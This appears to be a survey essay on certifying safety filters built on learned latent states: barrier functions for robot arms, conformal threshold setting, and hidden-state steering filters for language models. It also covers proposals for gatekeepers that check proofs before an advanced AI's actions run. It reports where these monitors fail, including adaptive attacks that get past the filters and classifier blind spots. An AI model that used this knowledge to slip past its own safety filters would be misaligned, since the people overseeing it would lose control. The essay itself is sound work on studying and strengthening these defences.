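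Other researchers train a barrier directly instead of learning V. In *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, Anand and Kolathaya (2025) aim for a provably correct barrier over the whole latent space. They train a barrier and a controller together for a simulated pendulum and a simulated car, using a loss at sampled points. Their evidence is plots of the barrier and some trajectories, and they acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee.

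*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) uses a barrier to plan the movements of a simulated arm with seven joints. An encoder compresses the joint angles and hand position from ten numbers to seven, and the planner moves through the resulting latent space towards its goal. If a step violates the barrier inequality, the planner corrects it. A decoder then turns the path back into joint angles, and a separate program checks them for collisions using exact geometry.

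With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of the plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions that used a classifier. With an obstacle in one of four known positions, 83.8% succeeded, but with randomly placed obstacles of random size, only 33.0% did. The barrier was trained on paths from a planner that ignored obstacles, and the corrected planner went to different latent states. In the random tests, the barrier was negative on average before each correction. When the barrier is negative, the inequality requires only a small improvement per step, so the planner could stay in the unsafe region for a long time.

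Even in the easiest setting, with α = 0 so the inequality didn't allow the barrier to decrease, 11.8% of the plans collided. The barrier may have been wrong, the approximate correction may not have satisfied the inequality, or a safe latent step may have decoded into an unsafe movement. The geometric check would catch all of these, but it requires the obstacle's position, which a robot in a kitchen often doesn't know.

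### What each system established

None of this research proves any of the four conditions for trust. In the table, "estimated" means the researchers checked the relevant part against data, and "assumed" means they relied on it without checking it this way.

| System | 1. Inequality holds everywhere | 2. Model error is known | 3. No unsafe state encoded as safe | 4. System stays in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
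| Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy | Estimated for the car, assumed for the arms | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Estimated for the car, assumed for the arm | Assumed |
| Seo and colleagues | Estimated for the car, assumed for the arms | Estimated indirectly, from disagreement | Assumed | Estimated, from disagreement |
| Kim and colleagues | Assumed | Estimated, from 16-step predictions | Estimated, from mutual information | Assumed |
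| Agrawal and colleagues | Estimated for the car, assumed for the arm | Assumed | Estimated, from labelled image pairs | Assumed |
| Anand and Kolathaya | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Ravula and Ramesh | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed, but failed with random obstacles |

The estimates for condition 1 come from comparing the learned V with the exact solution for the simulated car. This comparison tests the encoder, the latent model and the value function together, so we can't tell from it which one caused an error. Nobody knows the exact solution for the bag of sweets, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

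Condition 1 concerns only the latent model and the barrier, so proving it would not require better data. But in the first sweets experiment, the encoder turned each camera image into 98,304 numbers, far more than the verifiers described earlier can handle.

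## Can a statistical guarantee take the place of a proof?

A statistical guarantee can limit how often a safety filter accepts an unsafe action, and it works for an encoder of any size. It can't prove that a robot will never fail, because the limit covers one decision at a time and holds only while new situations resemble those in the data. The main method, conformal calibration, sets the filter's threshold from recorded unsafe actions. Other methods give probabilistic guarantees about the barrier inequality, the safety of a whole run, or the gap between the latent model and the real system.

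### Setting the threshold from unsafe examples

Suppose a filter gives each proposed action a score that rises with the danger, and refuses any action that scores τ or higher. The engineer chooses δ, the highest tolerable probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action. Conformal calibration, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, then takes three steps.

1. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training the encoder or the score, and compute the score of each.
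2. Let k be the whole part of δ(n + 1).
3. Set τ to the k-th smallest of the n scores.

Suppose the robot proposes a new unsafe action that is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 actions is equally likely. The new action's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The filter accepts the action only if its score is below τ, so the score must be among the k lowest. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. Ties can only lower the probability of acceptance, because the filter refuses a score equal to τ.

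For δ = 0.01, k is 0 when n is below 99, and the filter must refuse every action. With 99 examples, k is 1 and τ is the lowest score, so a single unsafe action that happened to look harmless determines how strict the filter is. With 999, τ is the tenth-lowest score, so it no longer depends on how harmless the nine lowest-scoring examples look.

This argument does not depend on the dynamics or on the size of the latent state, so it works as well for a state of 98,304 numbers as for a state of two. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy set the thresholds for their rice filters this way.

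### How the risk adds up

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the engineer might have collected, so the miss rate for the one set the engineer has may be higher. The true miss rate exceeds p if none of the 99 examples is among the lowest-scoring fraction p of unsafe actions, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁹⁹. This is about 37% for p = 1%, 14% for p = 2% and 5% for p = 3%. With 999 examples, the chance of a miss rate above 2% falls below 1%.

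Each unsafe proposal is also another chance for the filter to fail. A filter that checks 15 actions per second checks 54,000 in an hour. If one in a thousand is unsafe, that makes 54 unsafe actions. At δ = 0.01, the chance that the filter accepts at least one of them is about 42% if the misses are independent, and at most 54% however they are related. Keeping the hourly risk at 1% would require a δ of about 0.0002 and at least 5,399 recorded unsafe actions, each of which may be a spill on a real arm. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy recorded 150 deliberate spills of sweets, which would allow a δ no lower than about 0.007 even if they had saved every one for calibration.

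Exchangeability is the harder requirement, because switching the filter on changes the cases it receives. The recorded actions usually come from a robot without a filter. Once the filter blocks an action, the backup policy moves the robot to a state that the unfiltered robot may rarely have visited, and the next unsafe action is proposed from there. The engineer can collect new data with the filter on and recalibrate, but the new threshold changes the robot's behaviour again.

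### A poor encoder pays in refusals

Calibration gives the same bound for any encoder, and even a score drawn at random would satisfy it. At δ = 0.02, a filter using random scores would accept about 2% of unsafe actions but also refuse about 98% of safe ones.

Mootz and colleagues measured this drawback in their maze with the ball and the block. They call an action a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. They sort the recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

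Suppose the first cell holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and the third 20 safe actions and 9 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells. It refuses 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%.

The general proof uses the same count. Let cell j hold a_j safe actions and b_j hazards. To accept no hazards, the filter must refuse every cell where b_j is at least 1, including the a_j safe actions in it. The overlap is the sum of these a_j divided by the total number of safe actions. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share of the safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share that a filter accepting no hazards can refuse.

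The researchers compared the three designs from the earlier maze test: the ordinary world model, the one trained with safety labels, and the separate encoder. They trained the same kind of classifier on each design's latent state. They then calibrated all three classifiers at δ = 0.02 on 598 hazards, one per run, because hazards within a run resemble one another.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
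|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, but the separate encoder's filter refuses about half as many safe actions as the other two. The difference grows as the threshold gets stricter. At δ = 0.2, each filter refuses about 4% of safe actions, while at δ = 0.002 the three refuse 67%, 64% and 28%.

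The trained filters refuse far less than the overlap because they can make different decisions within a cell and may accept a few hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. The table uses 100 groups of latent states. With 50 groups, the separate encoder's overlap rises to 52–54%, and with 200 it falls to 37%. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so this measure is useful only for comparing encoders on the same data at the same resolution.

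Keeping the right information is not enough to avoid refusing safe actions either. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position. It refused a smaller share with the separate encoder, which had apparently put the information into a form that a small classifier could use more easily.

The bound depends heavily on the mix of cases. Most hazards in the data involved walls, so the first filter could miss 15.3% of the block hazards and still meet its 2% target overall. If all of a planner's unsafe proposals involved the block, the miss rate would be more than seven times the target.

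With the actual planner, the filter on the separate encoder reduced the share of episodes ending in a collision from 48% to 7%. The planner still reached the goal in 72% of the episodes where this was possible, the same as without a filter. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, 4% and 1%, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals because they kept stopping the ball. The 2% bound doesn't strictly cover these runs, since the calibration data came from random actions. The bound also assumes that braking always works after a refusal, and no later collision occurred in the 2,500 cases checked.

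### Adjusting the filter while the robot runs

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, but its guarantee covers only a long-run average. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses it to handle errors in the latent model. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. It maintains a radius that should cover the next error. The filter then finds the lowest safety value V within that radius of the predicted next state and judges the action by that value.

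The radius is a percentile of past errors. With a target miss rate of 20%, the filter starts at the 80th percentile. Each error larger than the radius counts as a miss and moves the percentile up by 4 points, and each smaller one moves it down by 1. The percentile can't drift far, because above 100 the radius is infinite and no error exceeds it, while below 0 every error counts as a miss. The upward and downward moves must therefore nearly balance, which happens when one error in five is a miss. Over T steps, the share of misses stays within 17/T of 20%, whatever the errors are. After 1,000 steps, about 67 seconds on the researchers' robot, the share is at most 21.7%.

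An infinite radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real, so Cao and Bansal cap it. They choose the cap from recorded runs, so the guarantee again depends on exchangeability. With the settings used on their real robot arm, the theorem gives at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the capped radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps. This is a weak guarantee, and it covers prediction errors rather than accidents. All the misses could occur in the few steps where the robot is in danger.

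The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement measure that Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy use to detect unfamiliar transitions stayed low because all their networks made the same wrong prediction. But the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the region, and the adaptive filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit when using the other filters.

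On the real arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images that were 10 steps old, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. But replays can't show whether a filter would make the robot stall. In a separate simulation with similar disturbances, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished.

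Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after the model has made an error that the encoder reveals. In the tank example there is no such error, so the radius would never grow.

### Checking a barrier at random states

Conformal methods can also replace the verifier in checking condition 1, that the barrier inequality holds throughout a domain. *CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural barrier, draws random states from the domain, and computes the worst violation of the barrier conditions at each state. If the conditions failed on more than a share p of the domain, the probability that N random states would all miss the failures would be below (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1%, 4,603 states bring this probability below 1%.

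The number of samples needed for a statistical guarantee doesn't depend on the number of state variables, whereas the number of regions in a proof can grow exponentially with it. The researchers tested problems with three, six and eight variables. A method that relies on a dense grid and a Lipschitz bound was practical only up to five variables. On the three-variable problem, in which a car avoids an obstacle, the barrier with a 99.9% guarantee also had a larger safe region than the barrier from the grid method.

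When a barrier fails the check, the program retrains it with a larger margin and checks again. Each check has some chance of passing a bad barrier, so ten checks at 1% each could bring the total chance to 10%.

A guarantee that covers 99.9% of states can cover far fewer than 99.9% of trajectories. Suppose a robot works in an area of 100 square metres, and its barrier fails only in a strip 10 centimetres wide across a one-metre doorway. The strip is 0.1% of the area, but every trajectory through the doorway crosses it. Tayal and colleagues describe their result as safety across the whole state space with the same probability, which doesn't follow from the theorem. In their simulations, though, the safety rates were close to the chosen percentages.

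Two similar methods have the same limitation. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) checks barriers learned from expert demonstrations, and *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) covers Lyapunov and barrier functions for learned robot motions.

Tayal and colleagues assume known equations of motion. With a learned encoder, the check would use the latent model instead, and the engineer would have to decide where to sample. Since almost no random point in a large latent space corresponds to a real state, a barrier could pass at 99.9% of the points and fail at every state the robot can be in. Sampling encoded images avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only situations like those in the images.

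### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A barrier for a system with random motion can limit the probability of failure over a whole run, so we don't need to add up the risks of separate decisions. *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers* (Schön, Zhong and Soudjani, 2026) uses a function B whose high values mean danger. B is never negative, is at most η at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average.

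If we treat a run as finished once it reaches an unsafe state, the average value of B after T steps is at most η + cT. Since B is at least 1 in every failed run, the share of failed runs can't exceed η + cT. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the risk is at most 2% over 100 steps and 11% over 1,000, but at 9,900 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk. If c is zero, the risk stays at or below 1% however long the robot runs.

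For an unknown system, the average rise in B has to be estimated from data. Schön and colleagues use recordings that each contain a state, an input and the next state. To predict B after a given state and input, they take a weighted average of its values at the recorded next states. Recordings that began with a similar state and input get more weight.

They then require the inequality to hold for every system within a chosen radius of this estimate. This adds a margin, comparable to Lγ/α in the transfer theorem, that is proportional to the radius and to a measure of how complex B is. A larger radius can also cover changes that happen after the data were collected, such as tyre wear.

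The guarantee requires a radius large enough to contain the real system with a stated confidence. Schön and colleagues note that the theoretical formulas usually give a radius far too cautious for practical use, so engineers often choose it by hand or estimate it by resampling the data. The certificate is then only as reliable as that choice. The theory also assumes that the recordings start from states and inputs drawn uniformly at random, which would mean repeatedly putting a real robot in dangerous states. Other results allow correlated data, such as recordings of ordinary runs, but correlated samples count as fewer than the same number of independent ones.

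### Measuring the latent model's average error

The transfer theorem requires the largest model error γ over all real states, but an average error is much easier to measure. Two papers derive guarantees from average errors. They treat the real system and the latent model as Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

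Their central idea is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. An encoder can merge such states without losing anything that affects future rewards. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the video game Asteroids, where the asteroids vary in colour but the colour doesn't affect play. A bisimulation metric measures how close two states are to being bisimilar.

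Gelada and colleagues train an encoder and a latent model to reduce errors in the predicted reward and in the predicted distribution of next latent states. They prove that if both errors are zero everywhere, states with different expected future rewards never share an encoding, provided those rewards vary smoothly across the latent space. The reward error can reveal a problem that γ does not. In the tank example, the latent motion is predicted perfectly, but a reward that depended on temperature would be impossible to predict from z.

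Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, extend these bounds to the probability of reaching a failure. Their latent model has finitely many states, so existing model-checking programs can analyse it. Let M be the average error in the predicted probabilities of the next latent state, taken over the states that the controller visits. Let β be the discount factor, which is below 1. The average gap between the real and latent discounted failure probabilities is then at most

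βM/(1 − β).

For β = 0.99, this is 99M, so an average error of 0.001 allows a gap of about 0.1. Estimating the error to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 3 million steps.

Delgrange and colleagues use these steps to estimate an upper bound on M that can be much larger than M itself. For each step, they take 1 minus the probability the model gave to the latent state that came next, then average the results. Suppose the real system moves to one latent state with probability 0.99 and to another with probability 0.01, and the model assigns exactly these probabilities. M is zero, but the estimate is about 0.02, and multiplying by 99 gives a bound above 1. The method can therefore give a useful bound for β = 0.99 only if the latent motion is nearly deterministic.

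The theorem also requires the encoder to preserve safety labels, so that no safe state shares an encoding with a failure. The researchers ensure this by copying the labels into the latent state. A simulator can supply the labels at every step, but a robot that can't see into the cup doesn't have them.

Averages are least informative about states that the controller rarely visits, as Gelada and colleagues note. Under a good controller, the states close to failure are among the least visited. If two real states share an encoding and the controller spends one step in 10,000 in each, the bound on the difference between their failure probabilities is 20,000 times the average bound.

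## Can a language model's behaviour be certified from its hidden states?

No published method proves that a language model's replies are harmless. Several safety filters run on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, and some have sharply reduced harmful replies in tests. The theorems behind these filters apply only to a classifier's score and assume a simplified account of how the hidden states change.

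### Text generation as a control problem

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

To apply a barrier, researchers treat the text so far as the real state x and the model's lower layers as the encoder E. The latent state z is the output of one layer, usually the twentieth, for the newest token. It is a vector of 1,536 numbers in Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The barrier φ is a classifier trained to be positive on hidden states from harmless replies and negative on those from harmful ones. The control input u is the change the filter makes to z before the upper layers process it.

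### How BarrierSteer corrects a reply

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a filter of this kind for four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main training data came from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. They used 320 of these for training and kept 80 for testing. They collected each model's replies to requests for these behaviours, and HarmBench's classifier, a separate language model, labelled each reply harmful or harmless.

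Every token in a reply gets the reply's label, so a few hundred behaviours yield about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model. The share labelled harmful ranges from 4% for Llama-2-7B to 54% for Ministral-8B. Even the polite opening words of a harmful reply are labelled harmful, so the classifier learns partly to predict later harm, as the value V does in the robot filters.

The barrier consists of four small networks, φ₁ to φ₄. Training pushes all four to be non-negative on harmless states and at least one to be negative on each harmful state. The filter merges them into one smooth function,

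φ = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κφ₁) + e^(−κφ₂) + e^(−κφ₃) + e^(−κφ₄)),

which is never higher than the lowest of the four and at most (ln 4)/κ below it. With κ = 100, the usual setting, that gap is at most 0.014. If φ ≥ 0, all four networks rate the state as safe.

Let z₀ be the hidden state at the previous token and z₁ the one at the new token. If all four networks are non-negative at z₁, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it takes the movement v = z₁ − z₀ and finds the closest u that satisfies the barrier inequality ∇φ·u ≥ −αφ. When v itself fails the inequality, the answer is

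u = v − ∇φ(∇φ·v + αφ)/‖∇φ‖²,

and the upper layers receive z₀ + u in place of z₁.

Suppose z is a single number, with φ = 1 − z and α = 0.01, and it jumps from 0.5 to 1.5. At 1.5, φ is −0.5, so u may be at most −0.005. The filter replaces the jump with a step of −0.005, which moves the state from 0.5 to 0.495, and that is safe. If z had instead gone from 1.4 to 1.5, the filter would move it to 1.395, which is still unsafe. This filter acts only once the state is outside the safe set, so a larger α strengthens the correction rather than delaying it, as in the coffee example.

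### Harmful replies before and after

The table gives rates without and with the filter. The adaptive attempts are a separate test that played no part in training.

| Model | Harmful replies | Harmful replies, adaptive attempts | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
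| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points. The one clear loss was in Qwen's maths score, which almost halved. Qwen scored nearly as low with three other methods that edit activations, and with BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength, so the cause may be something in the shared test set-up.

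Tran and colleagues give the correction strength as α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match their separate runs with α = 0.1. At 0.01, Ministral's rate of harmful replies was 8.6%. Gemma's 53% also seems to depend on the choice of α, since its rate at the six other strengths tested was between 64% and 73%, about the same as with no filter.

Stronger correction makes the model less useful. With α = 1, Qwen gave no harmful replies in the main test, but it refused 77% of harmless requests and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

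In a second experiment, the researchers trained a separate barrier on Qwen for each of 14 categories of harm and tested on requests from all 14 categories. The share of harmful replies fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. A barrier trained only on copyright violations cut the rate across all categories to 5.7%. The barriers may have learned something that harmful replies share, or the correction, at α = 1, may have been strong enough to disrupt harmful replies of any kind.

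### What the theorem guarantees

BarrierSteer's theorem covers a single correction. It assumes that the barriers are continuously differentiable and that, near the current state, z moves smoothly according to ż = u, so the filter can choose its velocity freely. Under these assumptions, the correction satisfies the barrier inequality for the merged φ. A state inside the set φ ≥ 0 then stays there locally, and outside the set the violation is multiplied by e^(−α) at each step, a reduction of about 1% for α = 0.01.

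If ż = u and u can be anything, every differentiable function is a control barrier function, because u = 0 satisfies the inequality wherever φ ≥ 0. Even a classifier trained to detect French would qualify, so passing this test gives no evidence that φ tracks harm.

The argument also treats the inequality as enforced throughout a step, although the filter checks it at only one point. For example, if φ = 1 − z² and z = 0, the gradient is zero, so the inequality allows any u, including u = 2, which moves the state to z = 2, where φ = −3. The discrete-time condition from the first section would rule out this step because it compares φ before and after. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

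Merging the barriers can leave that set empty. In the experiment with 14 categories, κ was 0.01, so φ can be non-negative only if the 14 barriers average at least (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264. The training loss stops pushing a barrier up once the barrier reaches zero on harmless states, so it does not push the average up to 264. Yet the filter worked far better with this setting than with κ = 50, which makes φ follow the lowest barrier closely but left 7.6% of replies harmful. The part of the theorem about staying in the set therefore explains little of the filter's success at κ = 0.01.

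*BarrierSteer*'s abstract for the ICLR conference mentions "enforcing safety guarantees", while its ICML abstract makes the guarantees "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". The second wording is more accurate, although the guarantee also depends on the simplified dynamics.

### Three other filters

An earlier method, CBF-LLM (Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue, 2024), applied control barrier functions to language models by constraining next-token probabilities instead of editing hidden states.

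*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP (Safety Polytope), the method most similar to BarrierSteer. SaP converts the hidden state into a longer list of features and counts the state as safe if the features satisfy a set of linear inequalities. When a state fails, an optimiser searches for a nearby one that passes. In Tran and colleagues' tests, this took about 191 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 2.4 for BarrierSteer.

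In the original tests, SaP cut the share of harmful replies from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2-7B and from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, with almost no change in MMLU scores. Chen, As and Krause acknowledge that SaP sometimes made Ministral incoherent and that they lack a rigorous theory for it. When Tran and colleagues retested it, 6.9% of Llama's replies were harmful, slightly more than without a filter, as were 23.9% of Ministral's. They attribute the weaker results to their stricter test, which used only behaviours absent from the training data.

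*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) adapts the reachability filters used on robots to language models. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets scores the text after each token, giving lower scores to more offensive text. A network then learns to predict, from the current hidden state, the lowest score the rest of the reply will receive. If the prediction is too low, the filter samples small changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest predicted score.

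As a monitor on Llama-2-7B, one version caught 98% of the replies that turned offensive and correctly passed 75% of the others. Across the models, it gave warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. As a filter, it made 54% to 85% of offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the model. The replies also became less coherent, and one from Llama included an instruction to imagine being a 5,000-millimetre snowstorm.

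Karnik and Bansal also tried SaP as a monitor on the same model, and it flagged over 99% of the inoffensive replies. The large difference between this and SaP's other results shows how much a filter's measured performance depends on the labels and the test.

### Does the latent model predict the next hidden state?

Condition 2 looks easier to meet for a language model than for a robot. The model is a program, so its owner can compute the next hidden state exactly for any text and any next token, without the uncertainty that cameras and friction introduce on a robot.

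But the filters don't use that exact rule. Karnik and Bansal point out that the full state of the computation is the key–value cache, which stores numbers from every layer for every token. In Llama-2-7B, each token adds 262,144 numbers to the cache, but the filters use only the 4,096 numbers of z. Two texts could have nearly the same z but different caches, and so continue differently. This creates the same unavoidable model error as in the example of the rising and falling coffee.

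The rule ż = u also misdescribes what a correction does. When a transformer computes the layer-20 output for a new token, it uses what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Changing one token's layer-20 output affects only the layers above, so it can change the next token's z only by changing which token the program picks. If the program picks the same token anyway, the next z is exactly what it would have been without the filter. A correction that lifts φ from −0.5 to 0.5 can therefore disappear one token later. BarrierSteer can still work because it checks again at every token and its corrections often change the words.

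Tokens also change the state in jumps, with no halfway point at which to intervene. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas coffee can rise only a limited distance between two camera frames. A sound argument would apply the discrete-time condition to the real next state. For each likely next token, the program would compute φ with that token added and allow only tokens for which φ is at least (1 − α) times its current value. If φ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative for the whole reply, provided that the program stops writing when no token qualifies. This method needs no latent model, but it requires extra computation for every candidate token.

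Some researchers keep time continuous by measuring it across the layers instead of the tokens. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain that in many networks each layer adds a small change to its input, much as a computer solves a differential equation in small steps. They also report that, for almost every choice of model weights, a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function if the filter controls one extra token at the start of the text.

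Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, build on this approach and require the classifier's score to stay a set distance from the danger threshold. They state that they do not model separate layers or random token choice, and that their guarantees apply to the idealised equations and the score. In a simulation with two tokens, the score still broke the margin in 2 of 150 trials (1.3%). They suspect this happened because the simulation updated the correction only at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates.

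Replies from users and tools are even harder to handle. An engineer can treat wind as a disturbance with a known maximum, but a user's next message or a web page the model opens can contain any text. A guarantee could restart with each reply, but it would then cover only that reply, not the whole conversation.

### What the classifier counts as harm

Condition 3 requires that the barrier not mark any unsafe state as safe. For text, the classifier's training labels determine the unsafe set. It is easy to guarantee that all printed text passes the classifier, since a program can withhold anything the classifier rejects. But no inequality on φ can show that the classifier's outputs match real harm.

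The choice of classifier makes a large difference. Karnik and Bansal's classifier checks for offensive language, so it can miss a dangerous instruction that is politely worded. It rated only 1.6% of Ministral-8B's replies as unsafe on a set of prompts written as harmful instructions. HarmBench's classifier, which checks for harmful help, rated 41% of the same model's replies to HarmBench's plain requests as harmful. The prompts differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but a certificate based on the first classifier would clearly provide little evidence about whether a model gives harmful help.

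The hidden state may also not reflect what later layers do. Tran and colleagues note that a state can look safe at layer 20 while later layers and the choice of tokens still lead to harmful text.

If the model can act through tools, safety can depend on things that are not in the text. A command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder holds temporary files and serious if it holds the only copy of someone's thesis. If the conversation is the same in both cases, so is z, and the fibre defect D includes the whole difference in harm.

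### How large a transformer can a verifier handle?

Condition 1 requires the inequality to hold throughout a region of latent space. Under ż = u, this is almost trivial to satisfy, as the French detector shows. A meaningful proof would have to use the transformer's actual computation, but verifiers cannot do that for models as large as the ones these filters protect.

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, is especially hard to bound. It multiplies uncertain quantities together and passes the results through an exponential function, so straight-line bounds quickly become loose. Several recent papers address this step, including *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

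Proofs that run through the layers of a pretrained transformer appear to exist only for models up to about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates at this scale for how parts of the model behave on a limited set of inputs around known sentences, such as paraphrases. These inputs leave out many of the states that a conversation could reach.

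*BlockCert* (2025) covers selected parts of a larger model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. It bounds how much these parts can magnify small differences near particular inputs, and explicitly makes no claim about all inputs. Its formula for combining layers multiplies an error in one layer by the magnification of every later layer, which is why depth is a problem. If 20 later layers could each double a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to more than 1,000.

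Memory is another limit. Standard bound propagation keeps all its matrices on one graphics card, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the work across two. One method halved peak memory but gave much looser bounds on deeper networks. Another left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. These savings help, but Llama-2-7B is more than 50 times as large as the smallest GPT-2, and its latent state has 4,096 dimensions to search.

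### Leaving the training data

Condition 4 requires the system to stay where the other conditions were established. Text has no counterpart to the walls that confine a robot to its workspace. BarrierSteer's barriers depend on which harms are in the training data, and Tran and colleagues leave broader tests in other languages and longer conversations to future work. A classifier that reads hidden states can also fail when someone deliberately looks for inputs it misclassifies.

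The model's upper layers learned to process the hidden states that its lower layers produce, and the filter may itself correct a state into one unlike any of these. This would help explain why strong corrections damage the model's general knowledge and make its replies less coherent.

### Can a filter be worth using without a proof?

Tran and colleagues aim to make harmful replies rarer and do not claim a worst-case guarantee. They argue that such a guarantee would require a perfect barrier, which no finite set of examples could produce. On this view, the filter should be judged by how it performs, and a fall from 51% to 1% on Ministral is valuable even if no theorem explains it.

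The experiments also suggest that the barrier formula's correction helps reduce harmful replies. A test on Gemma used the same trained barrier to determine when to act, but replaced the correction with one of two fixed changes to the hidden state. Harmful replies fell from 19.5% to 18.2% with one change and to 12.5% with the other, compared with 0.0% for BarrierSteer.

When a filter is judged by its performance, how it was tested matters more. HarmBench's classifier both labelled BarrierSteer's training data and scored its replies, so the results would not reveal any mistake the classifier makes consistently. A second judge, or people reading a sample, could reveal such mistakes. The test set is also small, and even a filter that never failed on 80 behaviours could fail on almost 4% of similar ones. The measured rates apply only to requests like those in the test. On Gemma, the filter that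 let through no harmful replies in the main test let through 53% under adaptive attempts.

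## What would such certificates offer for more advanced AI systems?

A certificate could limit what even a very capable AI does to a system that engineers understand and can measure, such as a chemical plant. It could not yet do this for a general agent on the internet, because nobody can write down how the rest of the world will respond to such an agent or which responses count as harm. The main proposals for advanced AI check each action the model proposes and leave the model itself unchanged, unlike the filters in the previous section, which change a language model's hidden states or its choice of words.

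### A checker between the AI and the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its outputs. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or computes a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

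"World model" has a broader meaning here than in earlier sections. A world model in this sense could be a set of hand-written equations, so "environment model" is a clearer name. In the coffee example, ż = u is the environment model, z ≤ 1 is the specification, and the barrier proof serves as the verifier.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim, in *Provably Safe Systems*, that provable safety is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. No system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. People could therefore require an AI they don't understand to submit a safety proof with every action it recommends. A separate program, called a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so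 the gatekeeper could be small enough for people to inspect.

Safety filters on robots check actions at the same point as a gatekeeper, but they use a learned score instead of a proof.

### Where neural certificates come in

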